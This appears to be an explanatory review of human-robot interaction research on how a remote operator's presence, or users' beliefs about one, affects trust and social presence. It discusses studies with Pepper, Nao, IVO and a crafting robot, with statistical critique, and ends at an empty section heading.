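# Teleoperated and autonomous robots: how the presence of a remote operator affects trust and concern

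## Who controls the robot, and what social presence and trust mean

Teleoperated robots are machines whose actions a person chooses, moment by moment, from a distance. Autonomous robots choose and carry out their actions without a person steering them. Both kinds serve, clean and care for people, and they can look exactly alike, but only a teleoperated robot has an operator, the remote person who steers or supervises it. Researchers in human-robot interaction want to know how this difference affects the user, the person physically with the robot, such as a customer, a patient or a resident at home. Users may or may not sense that someone is controlling the robot, and learning that a person is in control may make them rely on it more or less.

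### From teleoperation to autonomy

Suppose a robot has to bring a glass of water from the kitchen to a man in an armchair. Under full teleoperation, an operator in an office looks through the robot's cameras, drives it to the cupboard, makes it pick up a glass and fill it at the tap, and drives it back. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) describes such robots as vehicles for their operators that are idle without them.

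Under shared control, software handles some of the robot's actions and the operator handles the rest. For example, the operator clicks on the sink, the robot navigates there on its own, and the operator takes over for the delicate task of gripping a wet glass. Under full autonomy, the man asks for water and software does everything else.

The 2026 study *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* used much the same levels of autonomy for fetching food and drink in a kitchen. At the lowest level, people steered the robot with their eyes and triggered each action through EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. At the next level, they picked a landmark and the robot drove there alone. At the highest, they picked only the item they wanted. The robot's users gave the commands themselves, but the same division of labour applies when the operator is a stranger.

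Shared control comes in two forms, which Kim and colleagues call simultaneous and exchanged. In simultaneous control, the person and the software act at the same time, as when a robotic arm picks items off a shelf while a human sets its direction and speed. In exchanged control, only one of them acts at any moment, so a single robot can switch between full autonomy and full teleoperation within minutes. A person waiting for a glass would see one errand even if the robot drove to the kitchen by itself, failed to pick up the glass, was controlled by an operator for forty seconds and then drove back by itself.

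Designers build in this switching because full autonomy and full operator control both have drawbacks. A robot that runs alone frees the operator's attention but can get into situations that endanger people or the machine, while full operator control is safer but less efficient. The article *Human–Robot Interface for Embedding Sliding Adjustable Autonomy Methods* calls the choice a compromise between convenience and safety. Commercial products already make this compromise. 1X's household humanoid NEO acts autonomously by default, and its owner can book a company "Expert" to guide it through a chore it does not know, according to The NESS's *Is the Tech Really Ready For a Home Android* (2025), a post on a skeptics' blog.

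A single scale from human to machine control is still too simple, for two reasons. The operator and the software can both be heavily involved, as when one commander directs a swarm of drones. Other robots only play back a fixed script, with no operator steering them and no software making decisions. A user watching a robot wave hello can hardly tell whether its software selected the gesture or is replaying a script.

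Researchers use the word "autonomy" inconsistently. Kim and colleagues reviewed 500 research papers that used it, and 238 offered it only as a label, with no definition. Of the 235 that defined it or implied a definition, 178 meant that the robot runs without human intervention. Others meant the robot's ability to reason, set goals, or simply move about. These different meanings may explain why one study reports that more autonomy raises trust and another that it lowers trust. By Kim and colleagues' reading, the first study treated autonomy as how little a human intervened, and the second as how sophisticated the robot's thinking seemed.

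Users rarely see who or what controls a robot. They respond to its perceived autonomy, the degree to which they believe it acts on its own, whether or not they are right.

### Social presence

Social presence is, roughly, the sense of being with another social being. The term comes from research on telephones and video links in business. In 1976 the communication researchers Short, Williams and Christie defined it as the "degree of salience of the other person in the interaction" and the resulting salience of the relationship. They measured it by asking people to rate a medium on four seven-point scales: unsociable to sociable, insensitive to sensitive, cold to warm, and impersonal to personal.

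Kreijns, Xu and Weidlich (2021), in *Social Presence*, object that Short and colleagues' definition of social presence is ambiguous and that the scales measure something else. Rating the telephone as "cold", for example, expresses an attitude to telephones, not a judgement of whether the person at the other end felt real. The objection is stronger for robots, because Short and colleagues treated social presence as a property of the medium, and a robot's body and voice can stay the same while the user's belief about who or what controls it changes completely.

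A later questionnaire, the Networked Minds measure, is about the partner instead. Harms and Biocca (2004), in *Internal Consistency and Reliability of the Networked Minds Measure of Social Presence*, cut a pool of 100 statements to 36, in six groups. The groups cover awareness that someone else is there, attention, understanding of messages, understanding of feelings, how much each side's moods affect the other's, and how much each side's behaviour affects the other's. Most statements come in mirrored pairs, such as "I noticed (my partner)" and "(My partner) noticed me".

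Harms and Biocca tested their social presence questionnaire on 240 students, who each chatted for five minutes with someone introduced as a fellow student but working for the experimenters. Some met face to face, some used instant messaging and some used video. Face-to-face conversation scored higher than the two media on four of the six groups of statements. On awareness of the other, for instance, it averaged 5.11 against 4.51 on a seven-point scale. But the questionnaire distinguished poorly between the media. Video was expected to score higher than text but did not, and text scored higher on understanding messages (4.46 against 4.08) and understanding feelings (4.82 against 4.42). Harms and Biocca acknowledged that the questionnaire might not be sensitive enough, or that the theory might be wrong about what video adds.

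Equal social presence scores for two robot conditions are weak evidence that users experienced them alike. Sievers and Russwinkel (2026) had the same problem with care robots in *How to express social presence*. They gave conversational robots sight and a memory of earlier meetings, but only one of their seven questions on social presence showed a statistically significant difference.

With a teleoperated robot, it is also unclear who "my partner" is. The *Guide to the Networked Minds Social Presence Inventory v. 1.2* offers its scales for contact with humans or with artificial agents, so an experimenter can ask about the robot or about its operator, and an answer about one does not settle the other. Oh, Bailenson and Welch (2018), in *A Systematic Review of Social Presence*, require only that an entity appear sentient, whether a person or an algorithm controls it. An autonomous robot can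 therefore have plenty of social presence. Users can even feel the presence of a remote person in a robot that is running on its own, an effect researchers call pseudo presence.

Oh and colleagues also distinguish social presence from telepresence, the feeling of being in the distant place instead of the room where one's body is. Telepresence is mostly the operator's experience. The term can be confusing because a telepresence robot, a mobile robot that shows a remote person's face or carries their voice, is named for what its operator is supposed to feel, while the person standing beside it may feel something quite different.

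Arévalo Arboleda, Fischedick and colleagues studied the operator's experience in *An exploratory study on the impact of varying levels of robot control*. Their 45 participants followed someone through an unfamiliar room via a telepresence robot, with full control of its movements, shared control or none. Ratings of presence did not differ significantly between the three groups; median social presence was 5.14, 5.07 and 4.85 out of 7. Twenty-two operators complained that they could not tell how big the robot was or how near it stood to the furniture. The study did not measure how the robot came across to people in the room, and the person walking beside it was one of the experimenters.

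### Trust, on paper and in behaviour

Engineers who study automation usually follow Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Measuring trust*, an analysis of trust questionnaires, repeats this definition. Vulnerability is the important part. People need to trust a robot that brings hot tea to a frail patient, but not one that brings water in a plastic cup to an empty table.

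The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) is based on the idea that a person can be trustworthy in one respect and not in another. Ullman and Malle (2019), in *MDMT*, split trust into four dimensions, two about capacity and two about morality, with four items each. The items below come from the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024).

| Kind of trust | Dimension | Items |
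|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Reliable | reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent |
| Capacity | Capable | capable, skilled, competent, meticulous |
| Moral | Sincere | sincere, genuine, candid, authentic |
| Moral | Ethical | ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity |

It is less certain that people distinguish all four dimensions of trust. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle assigned 798 participants to 32 conditions, in which a robot's behaviour got better or worse on one dimension at a time. The answers fitted two kinds of trust better than four, because reliability and capability moved together, as did sincerity and ethics. The questionnaire can therefore identify a robot that people find competent but morally untrustworthy. Findings of a change in sincerity but not ethics deserve more caution.

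When a person operates a robot remotely, trust in the robot and trust in the operator are separate judgements. A patient may be sure that the robot's arm will not spill the tea but have no idea whether the operator watching through the camera is discreet. Whether something "has integrity" is a more natural question about the operator than about a motorised arm, yet a questionnaire given after the encounter may refer only to "the robot", leaving the patient to decide which is meant.

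Researchers can instead measure trust by watching whether people comply with a robot's request, rely on it without checking, or hand it a job they could have done themselves. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* rates delegation as a stronger sign of trust than reliance, because people can rely on a machine passively, but delegating means trusting it more than their own ability. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues had a robot ask visitors in a test house to show an identity document, help feed an absent friend's cat and dance with the robot, and recorded who agreed.

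Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust, because people go along with a robot for other reasons. Gul, Turner and Fuentes (2025), in *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, cite an experiment in which participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in science, and partly because they saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. Their review covers research on older adults and care robots from 2013 to 2024. Most of those studies took place in laboratories and relied on self-report, and many recruited healthy people without the disabilities the robots are meant to help with.

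### The hidden operator in the laboratory

Much of this research uses Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. The name comes from the story, in which a man behind a curtain operates the wizard. Experimenters adopted the method to study how people would treat a conversational robot before anyone could build one.

In a 2012 review of 54 experiments in which a hidden person, or "wizard", controlled a robot, Laurel Riek found that 72.2% used the wizard to handle speech. In 90.7%, the experimenters restricted what the wizard could make the robot say or do, for example by providing a fixed menu of replies, but only 11% restricted what the wizard could recognise. The typical "autonomous" robot therefore had limited responses but relied on a human's understanding. Only 3.7% of the experiments reported measuring the wizard's mistakes.

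Fallahi and colleagues told some participants that a person was controlling the robot and others that it was acting independently, though a person controlled it in both cases. Because the robot behaved almost the same way each time, any difference in response should come from what participants believed. This makes the method worth keeping, and close to ideal for questions about perceived autonomy.

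Using a hidden human operator, or "wizard", seriously limits what a study can show about real autonomy. Much of what researchers report about "autonomous" robots describes people's reactions to teleoperated ones. A human wizard rarely mishears a mumbled request or freezes in front of a half-open door, so trust in these robots may not carry over to robots run by software. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have begun to make the wizard unnecessary, at least for conversation. Sievers and Russwinkel's robots, for example, held open conversations without an operator. Each older study needs to be checked for who controlled the robot.

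### Two rival expectations

One expectation is that users will trust a robot more if they know a person is controlling it. The operator can notice that a patient is in pain, apologise for spilled tea and be held responsible for it afterwards. Oh and colleagues report that social presence is associated with trust and persuasion, including in a study of an online shop, where it was associated with trust and greater intention to buy. A human operator should provide more social presence than a program does. On this view, disclosure (telling users whether and when a person is in control) should raise ratings of sincerity and ethics in particular.

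The opposite expectation is that people will trust a robot less when a remote operator can see through its camera. A teleoperated robot in a bedroom lets a stranger see the bed, whereas an autonomous one is an appliance, though possibly one that records. Steven Novella, writing for The NESS, expected that many people would be squeamish about letting teleoperators into their homes. There is also some experimental support. Arévalo Arboleda and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rae and others in which participants lost trust when a telepresence robot was under remote control. If this view is right, telling people about the operator should make them more guarded, and the effect should be largest where they have most to hide.

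Even a clear difference in behaviour can be hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment by Torre and others in which people were less likely to swerve out of the way of an autonomous robot than of a teleoperated one. People may have swerved more for the teleoperated robot out of politeness to its operator, or because they trusted the software to avoid them but did not trust the operator to do so.

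## Two experiments that changed only what people were told

Users of a teleoperated robot react both to how the operator makes it behave and to knowing that there is an operator. Telling different groups different things about the same robot separates these two reactions. The method is fairly realistic, because people are poor at spotting an operator and most users will know only what a company or a member of staff tells them. In *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?* (Li, Dendo and colleagues, 2026), 50 viewers watched short clips of a humanoid controlled sometimes by a person and sometimes by software, and they could barely tell which was which.

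### Pepper and the absent friend's cat

Fallahi and colleagues ran their experiment in the Robot House, a four-bedroom home that the University of Hertfordshire has adapted for research. Each of the 33 participants, aged 19 to 40, played someone checking on a friend's home while the friend was away. Pepper, a wheeled humanoid with a screen on its chest, would be there to help with the cat. Sixteen participants were told that the robot acted independently, and 17 were told that a person was operating it. An experimenter triggered Pepper's behaviour for both groups, so only the second group had been told the truth.

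Pepper approached each visitor and asked to see an identity document. Visitors could refuse, and they later explained their decision. Next, Pepper asked them to put out food and water for the cat. They found two bottles, one containing red liquid and the other containing clear liquid and labeled "diluted cleaning solution". Pepper warned against the red bottle and approved the clear one, so visitors who followed its advice were trusting the robot over the label and risking harm to the cat. Pepper then offered a Sudoku puzzle on its screen, which visitors could solve alone or ask the robot to solve. Last, it invited them to dance, which Fallahi and colleagues expected some people to find uncomfortable.

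Participants then rated Pepper on the MDMT trust questionnaire and on a second questionnaire about how warm, competent and discomforting it seemed. In the table, the p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the story made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | "Autonomous" story (16 people) | "Remote control" story (17 people) | p-value |
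|---|---|---|---|
| Trust: sincere | 6.36 | 5.16 | 0.04 |
| Trust: capable | 5.85 | 5.10 | 0.14 |
| Trust: reliable | 5.62 | 5.13 | 0.35 |
| Trust: ethical | 6.01 | 5.88 | 0.94 |
| Warmth | 5.01 | 4.30 | 0.15 |
| Competence | 5.50 | 5.10 | 0.61 |
| Discomfort | 1.90 | 2.35 | 0.16 |
| Showed identity document | 13 | 12 | 0.69 |
| Filled the cat's bowl | 13 | 11 | 0.44 |
| Played Sudoku | 14 | 15 | 1.00 |
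| Asked for help with Sudoku | 10 | 13 | 0.46 |
| Danced | 7 | 8 | 1.00 |

Fallahi and colleagues predicted that people would trust the "autonomous" robot more and follow its requests more readily. Among the trust scores, only sincerity supported the prediction, and people's behaviour did not differ reliably between the conditions. All seven questionnaire scores were higher for the "autonomous" robot, but the same 33 people gave all of them. Someone who likes Pepper will tend to rate it higher on every score, so the seven results are closer to one weak piece of evidence than to seven separate ones.

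### What 33 people can settle

The sincerity result has a p-value of 0.0376, and sincerity is one of four trust scores. If there were no real effect, four independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.0125. The sincerity p-value is three times that. Including the social ratings and behaviours, there were twelve tests, and twelve independent tests would produce at least one false positive 46% of the time.

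The correction is strict when scores overlap, as these do. Fallahi and colleagues could also have justified testing sincerity alone at 0.05 if they had predicted an effect on it specifically, but their hypothesis was about trustworthiness in general. It is also odd that sincerity scores changed and ethics scores did not, since Ullman and Malle found that the two usually go together.

The results that showed no difference are just as shaky. With groups of 16 and 17, a comparison has the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about one standard deviation, which would put the average person in one group above roughly 84% of the other. For half a standard deviation, which psychologists call a medium effect, the chance is about 30%. Raising that chance to 80% takes 64 people per group.

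The yes-or-no behaviours are even coarser measures. Of the 16 people who heard the "autonomous" story, 13 showed Pepper their identity document, as did 12 of the 17 who were told about an operator. The difference would have been significant only if 7 or fewer of those 17 had done so. If hearing about an operator had put off one visitor in five, the experiment would probably not have detected it.

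Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect, because only a large gap can reach significance and some gaps are large by chance. The sincerity gap is about 0.9 standard deviations. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 points, which is hardly noticeable, to 2.2 points, which is very large.

The groups also differed in more than what they were told. The people who heard the remote-control story toured the observation room and saw the controller. Five times during the visit, the controller adjusted the robot and announced, "It's ready for the next scenario." The other group saw none of this. Repeated visits from a technician could make any machine seem less genuine, or remind people that they were in an experiment, whatever they thought about remote control. A cleaner design would have sent the technician in for both groups, perhaps as a maintenance worker for one of them.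 The remote-control group also happened to score higher on conscientiousness (85.3 against 69.8), a trait that Fallahi and colleagues link to following rules.

An earlier study by the same group helps explain the check-ups. *Agency Effects on Robot Trust in Different Age Groups* (Holthaus, Fallahi and colleagues, 2024) describes an online version of the experiment, in which 76 people watched first-person videos of a robot and chose whether to accept its suggestions, such as taking a glass from the table. Thirty-nine read that the robot was autonomous. The other 37 read that a person controlled it and saw a photograph of a control room. Neither trust scores nor choices differed between the two groups. Holthaus and colleagues concluded that they had conveyed the story too weakly, and suggested adding footage of an operator or repeating the message throughout. The tour and check-ups in the Robot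 House served much the same purpose, but stronger reminders tend to change more than people's belief about who controls the robot.

The online result is still informative, because groups of 39 and 37 would have detected a true sincerity effect as large as the one in the Robot House about 97% of the time. Either the online participants hardly took in the story, or belief alone affects sincerity less than the Pepper experiment suggests.

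Nobody can tell which, because neither paper reports whether participants believed what they were told. Some of the 16 may have guessed that a person was behind Pepper's comments on the bottles, which would have reduced any real difference. *Toward RAPS* (2024) proposes a multi-dimensional scale for perceived robot autonomy, on the grounds that single questions measure it badly. Experimenters could use such a scale to check what participants believed.

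If the sincerity gap is real, it goes against the expectation that a human presence makes a robot seem more honest, because Pepper scored higher when participants were falsely told it was autonomous. One of the items behind the score is "authentic", so participants may have marked down the Pepper described as teleoperated for speaking someone else's words, even if they trusted the operator. The questionnaire did not ask what they thought of the operator.

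The behaviour is hard to interpret because, as Fallahi and colleagues suspect, people may have complied simply as part of being in a study. The dance is a partial exception, since about half of each group declined it. People did therefore feel able to refuse Pepper something, and what they had been told made little difference to how often they refused.

Participants' ratings of Pepper were more clearly related to their existing attitudes than to the story they were told. Those who worried more about the social influence of robots found Pepper more discomforting (a correlation of 0.50) and less warm (−0.44). Fallahi and colleagues conclude that such attitudes predict trust better than perceived autonomy does. That conclusion goes too far, because none of the attitude scores correlated significantly with any of the four trust scores.

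In *Autonomy, Agency, and Trust*, a companion position paper, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues (2025) plan to code the video recordings of the visits for hesitation and response speed and to analyse the participants' written explanations. These analyses could show whether the five people who refused to show identification to a remotely controlled Pepper were thinking about the person at the other end. The group also plans new experiments on the robot's body and the type of task, but not a repeat of this experiment with more people.

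### A video, a story and forty adjectives

In *Anthropomorphism of Robots* (Crowell and colleagues, 2019), an experimenter read one of two stories to each of 99 American undergraduates. In one, the robot had artificial intelligence and could act fully on its own; in the other, a person controlled it from another room. The robot was never in the room with the students. They watched a three-and-a-half-minute video in which it described and demonstrated some of its abilities and chatted with a student about college football. About half saw Nao, a humanoid less than two feet tall, standing on a table. The others saw PeopleBot, a machine about five feet tall with grippers and a pair of speakers. Both robots followed the same script in the same voice.

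Crowell and colleagues expected the autonomous robot to seem more human than the remote-controlled one, based on a theory that people make sense of unfamiliar things by analogy with themselves. People have little reason to do this with a remote-controlled robot, since they can attribute everything it does to the person in the next room.

The students then marked each of 40 adjectives as true or false of the robot. Those who believed a person was in control marked more of the human social adjectives as true (p = 0.02), a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. They marked more of both the pleasant social adjectives (friendly, polite, sensitive, caring, sociable) and the unpleasant ones (rude, obnoxious, cold, impatient, aggressive), so believing in an operator made the robot seem more like a person but not necessarily more likeable. Students told either story marked more of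 the unpleasant social adjectives than the pleasant ones.

Crowell and colleagues propose that the reversal occurred because the students were judging an "indirect agent". In their view, the students treated the robot as an interface, and the friendliness or rudeness they reported was that of the person they imagined operating it. Crowell and colleagues cite earlier studies as indirect support, including one in which children showed more empathy for teleoperated robots.

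The explanation is sensible, but it came after the data and the experiment did not test it. Nobody asked the students whom they had in mind when they ticked "polite". If they were rating a person, one might expect the story to affect personality adjectives such as "organized" and "nervous" too, but those leaned the same way without reaching significance. The story also had no detectable effect on how students ranked 14 traits by how well they suited the robot, or on their answers to a questionnaire about its grace, usefulness and durability. So this finding, like the one about sincerity, is a single significant result among several measures. If the effect is as large as it looks, a repeat with another 99 students would reproduce it only about three times in five.

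Crowell and colleagues did not measure trust. Students were never asked whether they would rely on the robot, however friendly or obnoxious they found it, and they had nothing at stake because they were watching a video of someone else's conversation.

The warmth scores from the Robot House fit badly with one explanation that could reconcile the two experiments. On this explanation, people who know about an operator perceive a person behind the robot, so they find the robot more social but also less authentic, because it is passing on someone else's words. Pepper should then have seemed warmer to people who were told it was remotely controlled, but it scored lower (4.30 against 5.01). That difference was not significant, so it doesn't refute Crowell and colleagues.

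People may also differ in whom they feel they are dealing with, and an average across everyone would then hide the effect. In an older Japanese experiment, *Interacting with a Human or a Humanoid Robot?*, Yamaoka, Kanda and colleagues had participants make eye contact with a humanoid robot and touch it, after telling them that either a program or an operator controlled it. Two-thirds felt they were interacting with the robot itself, and what they had been told did not affect how much they enjoyed it. The remaining third felt they were interacting with a person behind the robot, and they enjoyed the encounter more, were less bored and stayed longer if they had been told that the robot was autonomous than if they had been told that someone was operating it.

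This split would explain why the story has such faint effects on whole groups. The explanation is tentative, because Yamaoka and colleagues could not assign people to the third who sensed someone, and the quality of the encounter may have shaped that feeling. If the split is real, a study of 33 people would include only about eleven who react to the story, five or six under each version.

### From video to live encounter, and to larger samples

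Crowell and colleagues used video because earlier work suggested that people react to filmed and live robots in comparable ways. A later series of experiments gives reason to doubt this. In *A Robot by Any Other Frame*, Wallkötter, Stower and colleagues (2020) varied how much of a mind a description attributed to a Nao robot, but not who controlled it. Online, where fewer than 80 people saw a picture and read the text, the description shifted ratings of the robot's mind by three-quarters of a standard deviation (2.79 against 2.14 on a five-point scale). When 99 students read the descriptions and then played a puzzle game with the actual robot, the ratings were 2.50 and 2.31, and the difference was not significant.

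Wallkötter and colleagues suggest that people learn so much about a robot from meeting it live that an introductory paragraph has little effect. They offer this tentatively, since the difference between the online and live effects was not quite significant (p = 0.069), and they recommend more than 200 participants for a proper comparison. Even that may be too few, because reliably detecting the live difference of 0.19 points, if that is the true difference, would take about 270 people in each group. A live encounter may well also weaken the effect of telling people who controls a robot. A sentence about a remote operator could strongly affect someone watching a clip but hardly affect someone whom Pepper is inviting to dance.

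*Factors influencing subjective opinion attribution to conversational robots* (2025) is the largest recent study that varied what people were told about a robot. Researchers at Osaka University showed 389 people a seven-second video of a robot saying hello. The robot was either Geminoid F, an android that closely resembles a woman, or Sota, a small and plainly mechanical robot. Participants read either that the robot had AI or that a person operated it remotely. They then rated how well it could understand 90 things, such as the enjoyment of food. The study collected ratings under both descriptions but did not compare them.

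Under both stories and for both robots, people credited the robot with more understanding if they thought it had better senses. The researchers looked for such influences within each case, so they did not test whether ratings differed between the stories. They also did not measure trust. In participants' free comments about the android, 32 of the 60 words counted under the AI story were related to "human", compared with 21 of 52 under the operator story. Crowell and colleagues would predict the opposite, but a gap of that size can easily arise by chance. Human-related words were rare for the small robot under either story.

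*People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (2025) compared autonomy with following a manager's rules, rather than with remote control. Participants read about a human or robot making an offer, and were told that it either made its own decisions or followed the rules. When the offer was unreasonably generous, they suspected more hidden costs if the agent was autonomous. In the Robot House, by contrast, autonomy was associated with higher ratings for sincerity. An agent that decides for itself can have its own reasons for offering a discount, but Pepper was selling nothing, so its visitors had little reason to suspect a catch.

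An operator may also matter to users because somebody else is making decisions in their home. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34 about robots doing household tasks. Having a third party program or operate the robot lowered their sense of agency, the feeling of being in charge, more than having the robot act autonomously did. The more risk they saw in a task, the more they wanted to keep that feeling. The sample is smaller than the one in the Robot House and consists mostly of women at one American university, so the direction of the difference between third-party control and autonomy is more certain than its size.

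*The influence of robot autonomy on sense of control and trust* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants' trust in a robot, measured with a game played afterwards, was unrelated to how much control they felt they had. Trust generally rose when the robot's autonomy was helpful, but these experiments changed the robot's behaviour, not just what participants were told about it.

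## Human operators and AI compared on the same robot

A robot usually behaves differently when a person takes over from software. It may detect a bag in its path, take longer to answer, or wait until the user has put down a cup. Some experiments use the same robot but give one group of users an operator and another group an AI. These experiments can measure which version users prefer, but they are less useful for explaining why, because an operator may do the job better, reply faster or lead users to suspect that a person is there. Each of these could affect trust by itself.

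Researchers need four groups of users to separate the effect of the robot's behaviour from the effect of users' beliefs about who controls it. An operator runs the robot for two groups and an AI runs it for the other two. In each pair, researchers tell one group the truth and the other the opposite. With 32 people per group, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of either the actual controller or what users are told. Most researchers have varied only one of these.

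### A person or a language model in Barcelona

In *Human perception in social tasks* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell Zulueta, 2026), participants did two tasks with a robot controlled by either a human operator or a large language model. The robot sometimes stayed in one place and sometimes moved around, and the model received no visual input. Human operators did better when the robot had to be aware of the space around it and reason about context. Participants viewed the AI more favourably when they needed quick access to wide-ranging information.

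The result about context may be due more to the missing camera than to any general weakness of AI. Neither a person nor a model could tell from a transcript where a visitor is pointing when they ask whether a parcel should go "over there". The result about information is unsurprising, because an operator has to look up an unfamiliar fact while the visitor waits.

*AI or Human?* (Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell, 2025) describes a similar experiment in more detail. The robot, IVO, has two arms and can move around a building. Of the 34 participants, 17 dealt with one of two human operators and 17 with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. In one task, the robot answered questions about a fictional university building, like a concierge. In the other, participants held a small package and decided whether to hand it over, and the operators had instructions to win their trust and complete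 the delivery. The operators and the model worked from the same document about the building and sent text to the same synthetic voice, and the same software moved the robot. The two versions therefore differed mainly in what the robot said and how quickly it replied.

Participants knew that they were taking part in a Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a human by conversing with it. Each met the robot four times and guessed after each encounter whether a human or an AI was controlling it. They were right in 71 of 136 cases (52%), about the rate expected by chance. They mistook a human operator for an AI 50 times and an AI for a human operator 15 times.

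This imbalance looks more like a habit of answering "AI" than a tendency to misjudge human operators, which is how Hriscu and colleagues treat it. Participants answered "AI" almost as often with an operator (50 of 68 encounters) as with the AI (53 of 68). The same habit would explain why participants who met an operator were less accurate the more confident they felt.

The design also made the two controllers more alike. The researchers modelled the AI's prompts on human replies from a pilot study and told it not to reveal that it was an AI. They told the operators to answer only from the document, and the operators' replies were more formal than the model's. Some participants wondered whether the researchers had made a human operator imitate an AI. Companies that give remote staff a strict script may get the same effect.

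Participants recognised the AI in 78% of all their encounters with it, and in six of the eight (75%) where it answered a question that its document did not cover. These figures do not support Hriscu and colleagues' further conclusion that the AI's invented answers revealed it to participants. The questionnaire asked who was in control, how sure participants were and why, but not how much they trusted the robot.

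### Who replies faster

In the 2025 experiment, the researchers slowed the AI down to imitate a person typing. They added a delay of one second plus about 0.3 seconds per character, so a 40-character response was delayed by 13 seconds. Participants ticked "response too slow" after 53 of the 68 encounters with the AI and 37 of the 68 with an operator. All 17 people who met the AI ticked it at least once.

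In the study by Hriscu and colleagues, users had quicker conversations with human operators than with the AI. Dividing the average length of an encounter by the average number of exchanges gives about 40 seconds per exchange with the AI and 22 with an operator in the concierge task, and 25 to 28 seconds against about 16 in the package task. These figures suggest a larger difference in actual response time than Hriscu and colleagues judged, but they include time spent speaking, and the operators may have given shorter answers.

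How the operator talks can also change this comparison. Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell Zulueta (2025), in *From automation to telepresence*, switched a humanoid from software to a human operator without telling participants, and tried different voices. Operators who type keep people waiting, and the team chose typing only because speech recognition garbled the operators' spoken replies. When participants learned of the switch, they strongly preferred the operator's own voice for its natural tone, fluency and faster replies. A better speech system could supply all three without an operator.

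Timing also affects whether people think a human or an AI is controlling the robot. Viewers in the study by Li and colleagues could barely tell a human-run humanoid from an AI-run one, but they tended to credit clips to the AI when the timing seemed rigid, the movements repeated themselves or the gestures did not match the speech. Making a system faster or smoother can therefore change who users think is controlling it, as well as how satisfied they are.

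### An hour of crafting

The clearest evidence that competence matters comes from a study of a physical task. In *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2025), people spent about an hour assembling and painting a wooden birdhouse while a one-armed wheeled robot fetched and returned gloves, wooden pieces and paint. A hidden operator controlled the robot for 20 people. For another 20, software trained on recordings of the operator chose when and where to hand things over. Neither group knew whether a person or software was in control.

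| Average rating | Hidden operator | Software | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.10 | 3.54 | significant |
| Fluency of the collaboration | 3.89 | 3.53 | significant |
| Intelligence | 3.70 | 3.33 | significant |
| Likeability | 4.00 | 3.80 | not significant |
| Human-likeness | 2.99 | 2.95 | not significant |
| Safety | 3.87 | 3.89 | not significant |

The p-values (0.002 for trust, 0.003 for intelligence and 0.019 for fluency) are probably too small. Participants rated the robot three times, once after each stage, and the analysis seems to have counted each rating as a different person's, because the test statistics are too large for 20 people per group. A rough recalculation with 20 people per group gives p-values of about 0.02 for trust and slightly above 0.05 for intelligence and fluency. The difference in trust is still large, at about 0.8 standard deviations.

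The software made visible mistakes, and an observer judged 37% of its handovers to be bad. It tracked only the person's upper body, so it sometimes misclassified a painting gesture as a request and interrupted. It could not detect what was on the desk, so the robot's arm could run into a birdhouse standing in the middle. Once it had classified a handover as finished, it stopped tracking the person and pulled the arm back while people were still trying to return something.

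The operator also adapted to each person, at first handing things to nearly everyone in the same central position and later varying the position and timing to suit their habits. The software correctly predicted the operator's choice of position 92% of the time in the first fifth of a session, but only about 71% of the time in the third and fourth fifths. Ratings rose significantly during the hour with the operator but not with the software.

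People seem to have trusted the robot more when the operator controlled it because it came at the right moment, even though it was slower. The operator's handovers took longer on average, and eight of the operator's 20 participants complained about slowness or waiting, but the robot spent less of the handover time waiting at the participant's desk.

Participants weren't told who controlled the robot, but their beliefs about it may explain some of the difference. *Crafting with a Robot Assistant* (2023) reports the operator's sessions, in which nine of the 20 participants guessed that a person was steering the robot, nine guessed that it was autonomous and two were unsure. With the software, three guessed a person, 13 guessed autonomy and four were unsure. Those who suspected an operator mentioned how well the robot adapted, while those who guessed autonomy mentioned errors that a human would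 have avoided. Hiding the operator therefore doesn't keep beliefs the same in both groups, because users infer who is in control from the quality of the work. The two groups also came from separate studies, not from random assignment.

### Software that can see

The craft robot's software was a small neural network trained on 20 sessions, and the language model in Barcelona had no camera. By 2026, researchers were connecting humanoids to far more capable models that could process images. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's Astra to guide a Unitree G1, the same type of humanoid that Li and colleagues used. The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen, recording video, distances and its own position, and Astra used these recordings to build a digital copy of the room. Astra then chose from ready-made skills, such as walking somewhere, picking up an object or opening a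 drawer, and revised its plan when one failed.

Someone then told the robot that they had forgotten their medicine, which was out of sight, and asked the robot to fetch it. The robot used its stored images to find the right drawer, handed over the medicine and, as asked, threw away a spoiled carton. These tasks required remembering where things are and working out what a vague request refers to, which are close to the skills in which Barcelona's human operators did better. Those operators were compared with a model that could not see, so their advantage may not hold over a robot with a camera and a map.

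HomeBody provides less evidence about other parts of an operator's competence. It demonstrates two chores in one kitchen, without comparing the robot to an operator or collecting user ratings. Neither chore required the robot to judge, over the course of an hour, when a person absorbed in painting was ready for the next brush. The robot may also still be slow, because the project's clip of it taking an object out of a drawer plays at up to 14 times real speed. A vision model would probably avoid the birdhouse, but people may still prefer an operator who waits for the right moment.

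### When the operator does the talking

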